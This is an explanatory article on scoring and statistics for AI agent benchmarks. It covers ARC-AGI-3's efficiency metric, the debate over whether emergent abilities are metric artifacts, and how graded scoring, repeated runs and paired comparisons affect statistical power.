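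$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent completes three of five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first, needs twice as many actions on the second and three times as many on the third. The level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.11, and the game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.11)/15, or about 12%. A pass/fail score for the whole game would be zero, although the agent completed 60% of the levels. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half marks are too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. Without squaring, the game score would be 20%.

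At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on a set of 55 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by completing the first level of four games at human speed and nothing else. A second model could get the same score by completing the first level of all 55 games with about 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline. Without squaring and with equal level weights, the second model would have scored about 5.5%.

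The scoring rule lowered results that were already poor. The foundation stops a run once the agent has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so any completed level scores at least about 4%. A model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored about 4% overall, so Opus 4.6's score implies that it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

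The foundation's comparison between people who "can solve 100%" of the games and models that score below 1% is less fair. The 100% means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Under the scoring rule, a person who finished every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%.

By November the scores were much higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It was the first model to reach 100%. Because of the squaring, both models may be closer to the human baseline on the standard setup than their scores make them look. If each model completed every level and was equally efficient on all of them, Fable 5.2 used about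 12% more actions than the baseline and Astra about 19% more.

The setup accounts for 30 points of Astra's score, and setups had affected earlier scores too. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed using other games from the benchmark. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold.

The score is also capped at 100%, even for an agent that needs half as many actions as people. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions as well, to separate runs with equal scores. Neither number measures how much an agent computes between moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring rule penalizes exploration quadratically but does not penalize internal reasoning. An agent could keep its action count low by running up a very large computing bill, which is why the foundation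 plots cost next to the score.

### Outliers and missing units

The limit of 1.15 in ARC-AGI-3 is meant to stop one freak result from dominating an average. The foundation's example is a level that takes people 20 actions but takes an agent 2 with an exploit. The same can happen with any score that has no upper limit. Suppose an agent has to speed up ten programs that each take an hour. It makes one 100 times faster and leaves the other nine unchanged. The mean speed-up is 10.9, the geometric mean is 1.6 and the median is 1. Running all ten now takes 9.01 hours instead of 10, which is a speed-up of 1.11.

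The last figure suits someone who runs all ten programs equally often, and the mean of 10.9 suits almost nobody. Evaluators of simulated businesses have the same problem. Five runs that earn 500, 500, 500, 500 and 8,000 dollars have a mean of 2,000 and a median of 500. An investor who can spread money over many such businesses might reasonably look at the mean, but an owner with only one should look at the median and the worst run. Reporting all the results takes no extra effort and lets both readers judge.

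A number that is easy to count can also be a poor measure of what people want. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for research. In the simplest model, research output is

$$Y = q_n^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta},$$

where $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive.

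AI may also write more lines of code than people do to achieve the same function. If it writes 1.83 times as many, Kwa's rough central estimate from an earlier trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. Productivity then rises 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Progress in AI also depends on computing power. Using another researcher's estimate of how much, Kwa calculates that even the 2.8-fold gain would make research and development as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa still thinks that coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

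Most jobs have no single number that naturally measures the result. A good program, for example, is fast, correct, secure and easy to change. An evaluator who scores only speed will tend to favour agents that sacrifice the other qualities, and combining them all in one score brings back the problem of choosing weights. For programs, evaluators can make the other qualities pass/fail requirements and score only speed. This is much harder for a business plan or a choice of research direction, where experts may have to compare the finished work directly. Scores based on measured quantities and scores given by judges can also disagree. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge evaluates what the model delivers.

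## Are sudden jumps in ability real or made by the metric?

Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether sudden jumps in benchmark scores are real. The jumps appear in plots of test scores against a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. Most benchmarks have a pass mark, so their scores can contain threshold artifacts, unlike running times. The argument began with language models that answer single questions, and most of the evidence still comes from them.

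### Abilities that appeared suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In its plots, scores stay at the level of guessing while training computation grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise. GPT-3 models got almost no short arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

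Experts had already misread flat curves. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected a flaw in the design. PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance, so more scale was enough. But the size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not.

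Wei and colleagues saw that the metric might be partly responsible for the jumps. If a long answer has to match exactly, small gains in each part don't show in the score until nearly all parts are right. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model only picks an option.

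### The argument that the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the metric explanation in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, as ℓ(N) = (c/N)^β, where c and β are positive constants. The model then gets a token right with probability e^(−ℓ), and if errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens exactly right with probability

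$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

This is the 20-step task from the first section, with tokens as the steps. According to this formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by a factor of about 22, however long the answer is. On the usual plot, with model size on a logarithmic scale, a longer answer therefore shifts the curve towards larger models without making it steeper. If the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, the rise is gradual and takes about four and a half tenfold increases in size.

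Schaeffer and colleagues identify two more factors that make a gradual rise look sudden: too few test questions to detect low success rates, and too few large models. The four GPT-3 models they could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Much of a gradual rise could occur within the 26-fold gap between the two largest models and would look like a single jump.

They tested the explanation in three ways. They kept the GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and changed only the scoring. Exact-match accuracy jumped on longer answers, while token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

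Schaeffer and colleagues next examined published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. If jumps depend only on the model and the task, they should appear under every reasonable metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. In a list of jumps identified by hand, over 92% were under exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, jumps in multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities assigned to the options.

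Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved smoothly as they grew, but their scores jumped when the metric counted only pictures rebuilt with an error below some cut-off. Scores also jumped when networks got credit only for classifying several handwritten characters in a row correctly.

The arithmetic test is the strongest of these because it scores the same answers in two ways. The image test shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that this happened in language models. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all do, we would expect a figure that high even if every jump were real.

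Schaeffer and colleagues made a narrower claim than people often attribute to them. They wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They added that the best metric depends on what people want, and that they knew of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the effect exists only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats the argument as being about predictability. On its reading, evaluators may keep using pass/fail metrics, but a jump isn't emergent if a smoother metric would have made it predictable.

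### Forecasting with a smoother score

OpenAI had tried such a forecast before GPT-4 was finished. Taking logarithms in the formula above gives −log(accuracy) = L × ℓ(N), which is a simple power law with no visible jump. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) applied a similar relation to HumanEval, the set of short programming problems from the second section. If C is the training computation and P is a set of problems, the relation is

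$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = a\,C^{-b},$$

where the left side averages over the problems in P, and the positive constants a and b come from fitting smaller models. This average is the mean log pass rate with its sign reversed.

The logarithm gives progress on hard problems far more weight than the plain success rate does. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and its successor does the same on the first but passes the second 1% of the time. The success rate over the two problems rises only from 45.05% to 45.5%, while the negative mean log pass rate falls from 3.5 to 2.4.

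OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates using models with at most a thousandth of its computation, and recorded the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it needs problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts. This excludes problems that small models never solve, where a jump would surprise people most.

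A later study, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), partly avoids this restriction by averaging the pass rates over all problems before taking the logarithm, so a single unsolved problem doesn't make the score infinite. The method was tested on mathematics problems with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On school-level word problems, forecasts of the largest model's score were reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of its compute. The error in the negative log of pass@1 was then around 10%. If the true pass rate were 5%, a 10% error would put the forecast at about 3.7% or 6.7%.

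### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A question with four options involves no long chain of tokens, so the formula above can't explain jumps there. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a different difficulty. Whether a model gets the question right depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Four invented models illustrate this:

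| | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Right option's share of the total | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.75 | a guess |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | a guess |
| Model 3 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 | right |
| Model 4 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.62 | wrong |

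Models 3 and 4 give the right option the same probability, but only model 3 answers correctly. So even a perfect forecast of that probability would not be enough to predict whether a model answers correctly.

The 2024 study covered five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely a model's score tracked the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right option. Only 40% of questions had a correlation that high when the score was the right option's share of the probability given to all the options, and accuracy did worse. Switching to the Brier score didn't help. This weakens the practical advice people took from the mirage argument, because a continuous score can be as hard to forecast as the share it is based on.

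Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the result on that question changes only if one of them is competing with the right answer, so the shifts don't cancel out.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied to the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting test scores against pretraining loss, a model's average loss on its training text. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well regardless of size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and mathematics word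 problems in both languages), models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also scored the two sets of exam questions by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but they argue that this means little. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5 if the right answers are spread evenly. One that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is much better, yet neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had made jumps disappear, and conclude that only the largest model did better than guessing. This conclusion depends on an assumption about how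 the Brier scores were scaled.

Models 1 and 2 in the table help explain how both sides can be right. Model 2 gives the correct option ten times the probability that model 1 does, so its loss on the answer is much lower. But it also gives the wrong options ten times the probability. It has learned that the answer should be one of the four letters, but it still can't tell which one is correct. A smooth fall in loss can therefore come before any ability to answer the questions.

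Du and colleagues found that scores are flat when a model's loss is above 2.2 and climb gradually as the loss falls below that. This is good evidence that someone looking only at the weaker models could not have predicted the improvement, but it isn't evidence of a sudden jump. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for real jumps. Most plots show one trained model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that could do it and models that mostly couldn't.

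In such a case, the average hides the jumps. Suppose that successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the share of successful models rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% as size increases. The average score rises smoothly from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, though no model scores near 39% or 56%. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden rise, and the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found that the average in their data changed fairly smoothly while the most common result jumped.

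To check whether exact match had produced the clusters, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged this over the answers, and still found two clusters. This score is continuous, but it depends only on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so it resembles exact match more than the average loss over all tokens would.

Their experiment with language models doesn't have this weakness. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model with random weights, trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all of them scored roughly as well as guessing or better. The two groups were also visible in the ordinary loss on the answers,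 where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The losses on the training text formed only one cluster.

So two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ whichever metric is used. But the group that scored near zero had failed to give answers in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller problem than not knowing law or physics. The models were also small, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see whether its abilities cluster.

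*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) offers weaker support. Hong and Hong trained one model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter and tracked statistics such as word length and the number of correct words. These changed abruptly early in training, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong treat their measures as continuous and therefore free of threshold artifacts, but a word is correct only if every letter is. Counting correct words therefore requires a whole sequence of steps to be right, as do the metrics that the mirage argument criticizes.

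Researchers still disagree about whether the jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

### What carries over to agents

Agents often need many more correct steps than a model that adds two numbers, so their success rates climb over a much narrower range of per-step accuracy. Long tasks will therefore probably produce many zeros followed by rapid gains, even if the model improves gradually. METR's time horizons have grown fairly smoothly even though agents went from failing particular tasks to passing them.

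The smooth scores from the dispute are harder to transfer to agents. A sum has one correct sequence of digits, so the probability that a model gives to that sequence is a sensible measure. But a bug can have many correct fixes, and an agent's next action depends on what its tools have returned. A model may give a tiny probability to the reference solution even if it nearly always finds another solution. Developers of closed models also often don't publish token probabilities. Evaluators of agents therefore mostly have to use pass rates over repeated runs or partial credit.

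Running one agent eight times measures how consistent that agent is, but it can't show whether a second model trained with the same recipe would have learned the skill. If Zhao and colleagues' result holds for large models, a developer could see an ability appear in one model and wrongly credit a change in the recipe.

Agents have to write their commands in a form that the software accepts, which is probably their equivalent of the multiple-choice format. A model that can't do this reliably would score close to zero on every benchmark that uses that form, however much it knew about the tasks. Once it learned the form, its scores might rise on all of them at once. The jump would reflect a real new ability, but it would be little evidence of skill in programming or research.

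### Three claims that people run together

People who call a jump a mirage may mean that the metric created it, that it was predictable, or that it doesn't matter in practice. These claims need different evidence.

To test whether the metric created a jump, evaluators can score the same outputs more finely, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did with arithmetic. For agents, they can rescore saved runs by the steps or requirements completed. If the finer score rises steadily across models while the success rate jumps, the pass mark probably caused the jump. Evaluators also need to check the finer score, since it could be rising only because agents have learned the required format.

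A jump can be hard to predict even if the metric created it. A forecaster also needs to know how the smooth quantity translates into success, and small errors in forecasting that quantity can become large errors in the predicted success rate. If a forecaster expects an agent to get 97% of steps right, give or take two points, its success rate on a 20-step task could be anywhere from 36% to 82%. A real jump can also be partly predictable. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the share of successful models changed gradually, so a researcher could estimate the chance of success at the next size without knowing whether any particular model would succeed.

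Whether a jump matters depends on what people do with the agent's work. Suppose a job takes an employee 60 minutes, checking the agent's attempt takes 15, and the employee has to start again if the attempt failed. With a success rate s, using the agent saves 60 × s − 15 minutes per job on average, so it wastes time if s is below 25%. If the job has 20 independent steps that must all be right, an agent that gets 90% of steps right wastes about 8 minutes per job. At 95% it saves between 6 and 7 minutes, and at 98% it saves 25. The rise in strict success is a threshold artifact, but it also shows the agent becoming worth using, which a manager could easily miss if they knew only that the share of correct steps had gone from 90% to 95%.

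## Does finer scoring find differences with less testing?

Evaluators can only notice that an agent has become worth using if they test it enough to tell a real improvement from luck. Long runs are expensive, so a score that found the same difference with fewer runs would be valuable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that a pass/fail test yields only one bit after a lot of work, and suggests that small, hard benchmarks will probably need to yield more information per task. Graded scores seem to do that, and they save a great deal of testing when agents hardly ever pass. When agents pass fairly often, the saving can be small or nonexistent, and evaluators can often gain more by running the two agents they are comparing on the same tasks.

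### Two sources of error in a success rate

The standard error of a success rate is roughly how far the measured rate would typically fall from the true rate if someone repeated the whole test. Part of it comes from which tasks happened to be in the benchmark, and part from chance in how the runs went.

Milletarì and Kundu derive both parts. Suppose evaluators draw M tasks at random from a large population and run the agent N times on each. If the agent passes a task with probability ρ, one run has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ), and the average of N independent runs has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)/N. The probability ρ also differs from task to task, with variance τ². The observed pass rate on a randomly drawn task varies for both reasons, so the two variances add, and averaging over M tasks divides the sum by M:

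$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

In the population from the first section, the agent passes 75% of tasks with probability 0.2 and the other 25% with probability 0.8, so its overall success rate is 0.35. The variance between tasks is 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.35)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.35)² = 0.0675. The variance within a task is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both kinds. With 100 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

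| Runs per task | For all tasks of this kind | For these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 0 |

The last column leaves out τ² because the difficulty of other tasks doesn't matter to someone who cares only about these 100. NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on a fixed set of tasks benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across the wider population of similar tasks generalized accuracy. It says that the two need different estimates of uncertainty and that evaluators often don't make clear which one they mean.

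With 500 runs, the standard error is 3.2 points for five runs on each of 100 tasks and 2.1 points for one run on each of 500 tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) derives the general rule that, for a fixed number of runs, the error is smallest with as many tasks as possible and few runs of each. The rule does not account for the cost of writing tasks, which is often high. Evaluators also need repeated runs to measure pass^k.

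A common mistake is to treat repeated runs as extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where the correct standard error is 7.3 points. Counting the 400 runs as independent gives 2.5 points, which would make many chance differences look real. The same problem affects graded scores. In *Bank-World*, a model named Sol had a mean graded score of 0.638 over 200 runs covering only 25 tasks. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would extend at most about 0.07 either way. The benchmark's designers instead resampled whole tasks and got an interval from 0.484 to 0.784.

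### How many tasks a comparison needs

Statistical power depends on the size of the true difference relative to its standard error. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first requirement plus 0.84 for the second). If evaluators test two agents on separate sets of 100 tasks from the population above, with one run per task, the difference has a standard error of about 4.8 × √2 = 6.7 points. They could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more. Unlimited runs per task would lower that threshold to about 10 points.

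Turning the calculation round gives the number of tasks per agent. If V is the variance of the scores and δ is the true difference between the agents' averages,

$$n \approx 2.8^2 \times \frac{2V}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7 \times \frac{V}{\delta^2}.$$

A finer score usually lowers V, but it can lower δ as well. Suppose two agents pass about half their tasks and their success rates differ by 10 points. V is then about 0.25, and V/δ² = 0.25/0.10² = 25. A graded score might have half the standard deviation, which makes V 0.0625. If the agents differ by only 5 points on that score, V/δ² = 0.0625/0.05² = 25 again. Both tests need about 390 tasks per agent, so the finer score doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

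Graded scoring reduces the number of tasks needed only if the standard deviation shrinks by a larger factor than the gap. With the same variance of 0.0625, evaluators would need about 150 tasks to detect a gap of 8 points, but almost 1,100 to detect a gap of 3 points, nearly three times as many as with pass/fail.

The 20-step task from the first section shows where the savings are likely to be. The graded score is again the share of steps done correctly, under the same assumptions. The last two columns give the runs needed per agent for 80% power:

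| Chance of getting a step right, for the two agents | Success rates | Runs with pass/fail | Runs with graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.1% and 1.2% | about 830 | 15 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 12% and 36% | 47 | 22 |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 67% and 82% | 129 | 116 |

For agents that score near the bottom of the scale, graded scoring reduces the testing needed by a factor of more than 50. For the two strongest agents, it saves only about a tenth, which would hardly justify the effort of designing the milestones.

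These figures overstate the advantage of the graded score because they assume that steps are independent. Under that assumption, the number of correct steps contains all the information in a run about the agent's ability, so no other score could do better. In real runs, errors tend to occur together. If the results of any two steps in a run had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the graded score would be 4.8 times as large as with independent steps.

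### What happened when researchers scored the same runs both ways

In *Act As a Real Researcher*, agents' average share of test cases passed was 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points higher than their success rate. The difference was largest for weaker models because they more often solved only part of a problem. Partial credit therefore narrowed the gap between weak and strong agents by up to about 14 points. Whether this reduced statistical power depends on how much the variance also fell.

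*Bank-World* found a modest gain from graded scoring. On single-turn tasks judged by Sol itself, the mean graded score supported Sol's lead over both Grok and Opus after correcting for the number of comparisons, while the success rate supported only its lead over Grok. On multi-turn tasks, neither score showed a clear difference between the models. This may be partly because a failed automatic check reduced the score to zero in six of those tasks, which made the graded score behave more like pass/fail.

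The gains are larger when good agents all clear the same pass mark. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. The ten best agents on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, have different contest scores but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. When Dong and colleagues reran Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass/fail results differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests don't measure. More pass/fail runs wouldn't have revealed either difference.

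More runs don't correct for faulty tests either. Dong and colleagues found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error introduced by the benchmark's tests. A standard error measures only random variation, so it can be tiny even when the scorer rejects correct work.

Continuous scores also vary from run to run, so a precise score from a single run is still weak evidence about the agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) examined agents on four scientific tasks, repeating each combination of settings several times. Among genuine attempts, the settings explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9% was variation between runs with the same settings. In 42% of combinations, the agent finished the task in some runs and not in others.

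### How much repeated runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation for pass/fail scores on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Within each combination, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. DeepSWE-preview in their simple scaffold scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. Someone who ran it once before a change and once after could report a three-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

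A temperature of zero should make a model choose the most likely token every time, but runs still varied, probably because of rounding and servers processing requests together. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

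Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model being tested. DeepSWE-preview's average in the simple scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can also turn noise that averaging over repeated runs would remove into differences between tasks, which averaging can't remove. A model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at a lower temperature, always get the first right and the second wrong.

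Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 task attempts. These figures apply only to these 500 tasks. Evaluators who want to generalize to other bugs must also account for variance between tasks.

Repeating runs is less useful when they mostly agree. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often METR's runs of one agent at one task, normally six, all had the same result. They found that 83% of these sets were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities. This can happen without one run affecting another. As METR found with GPT-5, an agent can pass every run of one task and fail every run of another that takes people about as long, even though the curve gives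 it the same chance on both.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation r, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. N runs of one task are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

runs on different tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's population, r is 0.0675/0.2275, or about 0.30, and six runs are worth 2.4. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* regards an r of 0.75 or more as good reliability, and at 0.75 six runs are worth only 1.3. Bjarnason and colleagues' results imply an r of about 0.8 for DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold and 0.5 in the other, although ten repetitions give only a rough estimate. An agent that does the same thing every time is convenient for its users, but evaluators learn little by running it again.

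### Continuous scores for language models

The best evidence that finer scoring increases statistical power comes from tests of language models without tools. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the usual scores on 30 benchmarks with a continuous score, bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints. They divided both by the average score so that the units cancel.

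For models with a billion parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, it rose only from 11.8 to 14.9. The largest gains were mainly on mathematics and code problems that such small models could hardly solve, so finer scoring again helped mostly where performance was near the floor.

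Heineman and colleagues also checked whether the better ratio led to better decisions. Developers often train small models on two datasets to find out which one would suit a larger model. On Minerva MATH, the ranking of small models by exact answers agreed with the ranking of larger ones 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With bits per byte, it agreed 90% of the time. Using bits per byte improved agreement on 90% of the benchmarks, though on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, agreement fell from 73.3% to 72.7%. It also improved forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score on 73% of benchmarks, but on the reading test SQuAD the forecast error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

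None of these were agent tasks, and the noise came from differences between checkpoints of one model during training, not between runs of a finished agent. Bits per byte also depends on a single reference answer, which makes it hard to use for agents.

Miller's example shows how much a continuous score could reduce testing in the best case. Each model's score on a question is the probability it gives to the right answer, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer without changing the gap between two models. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 730 questions. (Miller gives 969, but that figure uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, where these conditions imply 1/12.) If each model instead gave one sampled answer per question, marked right or wrong, it would take about 3,600. A milestone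 score is unlikely to reduce testing as much, because the share of a task that an agent finished isn't its probability of passing.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Pass/fail scores can gain power in a similar way. If both agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and average the differences. Tasks that are hard for both agents then no longer add to the error. With M tasks and N runs of each, Miller's formula for the variance of the average difference is

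$$\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/N + \sigma_B^2/N}{M},$$

where σ² is an agent's average variance within a task, and ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the agents' pass probabilities. If one agent is better by the same amount on every task, ω² is zero.

Suppose a second agent passes the two kinds of task in Milletarì and Kundu's population with probabilities 0.25 and 0.85, 5 points better on each. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference, in points, is:

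| Runs per task | Each agent on different tasks | Both agents on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

When both agents attempt the same tasks, 11 runs of each task are enough to detect the 5-point difference with 80% power, but no number of runs would be enough if they attempted different tasks. The advice to prefer more tasks over more runs therefore applies less to paired comparisons. Repeated runs can make these much more precise, even though they add little to an estimate of one agent's general success rate.

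Wang found a similar pattern in real results. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models typically have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. On most of the benchmarks Wang studied, run-to-run noise was larger than the noise from the choice of tasks once the comparison was paired. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified with two models trained from the same starting point, run-to-run noise was about six times as large.

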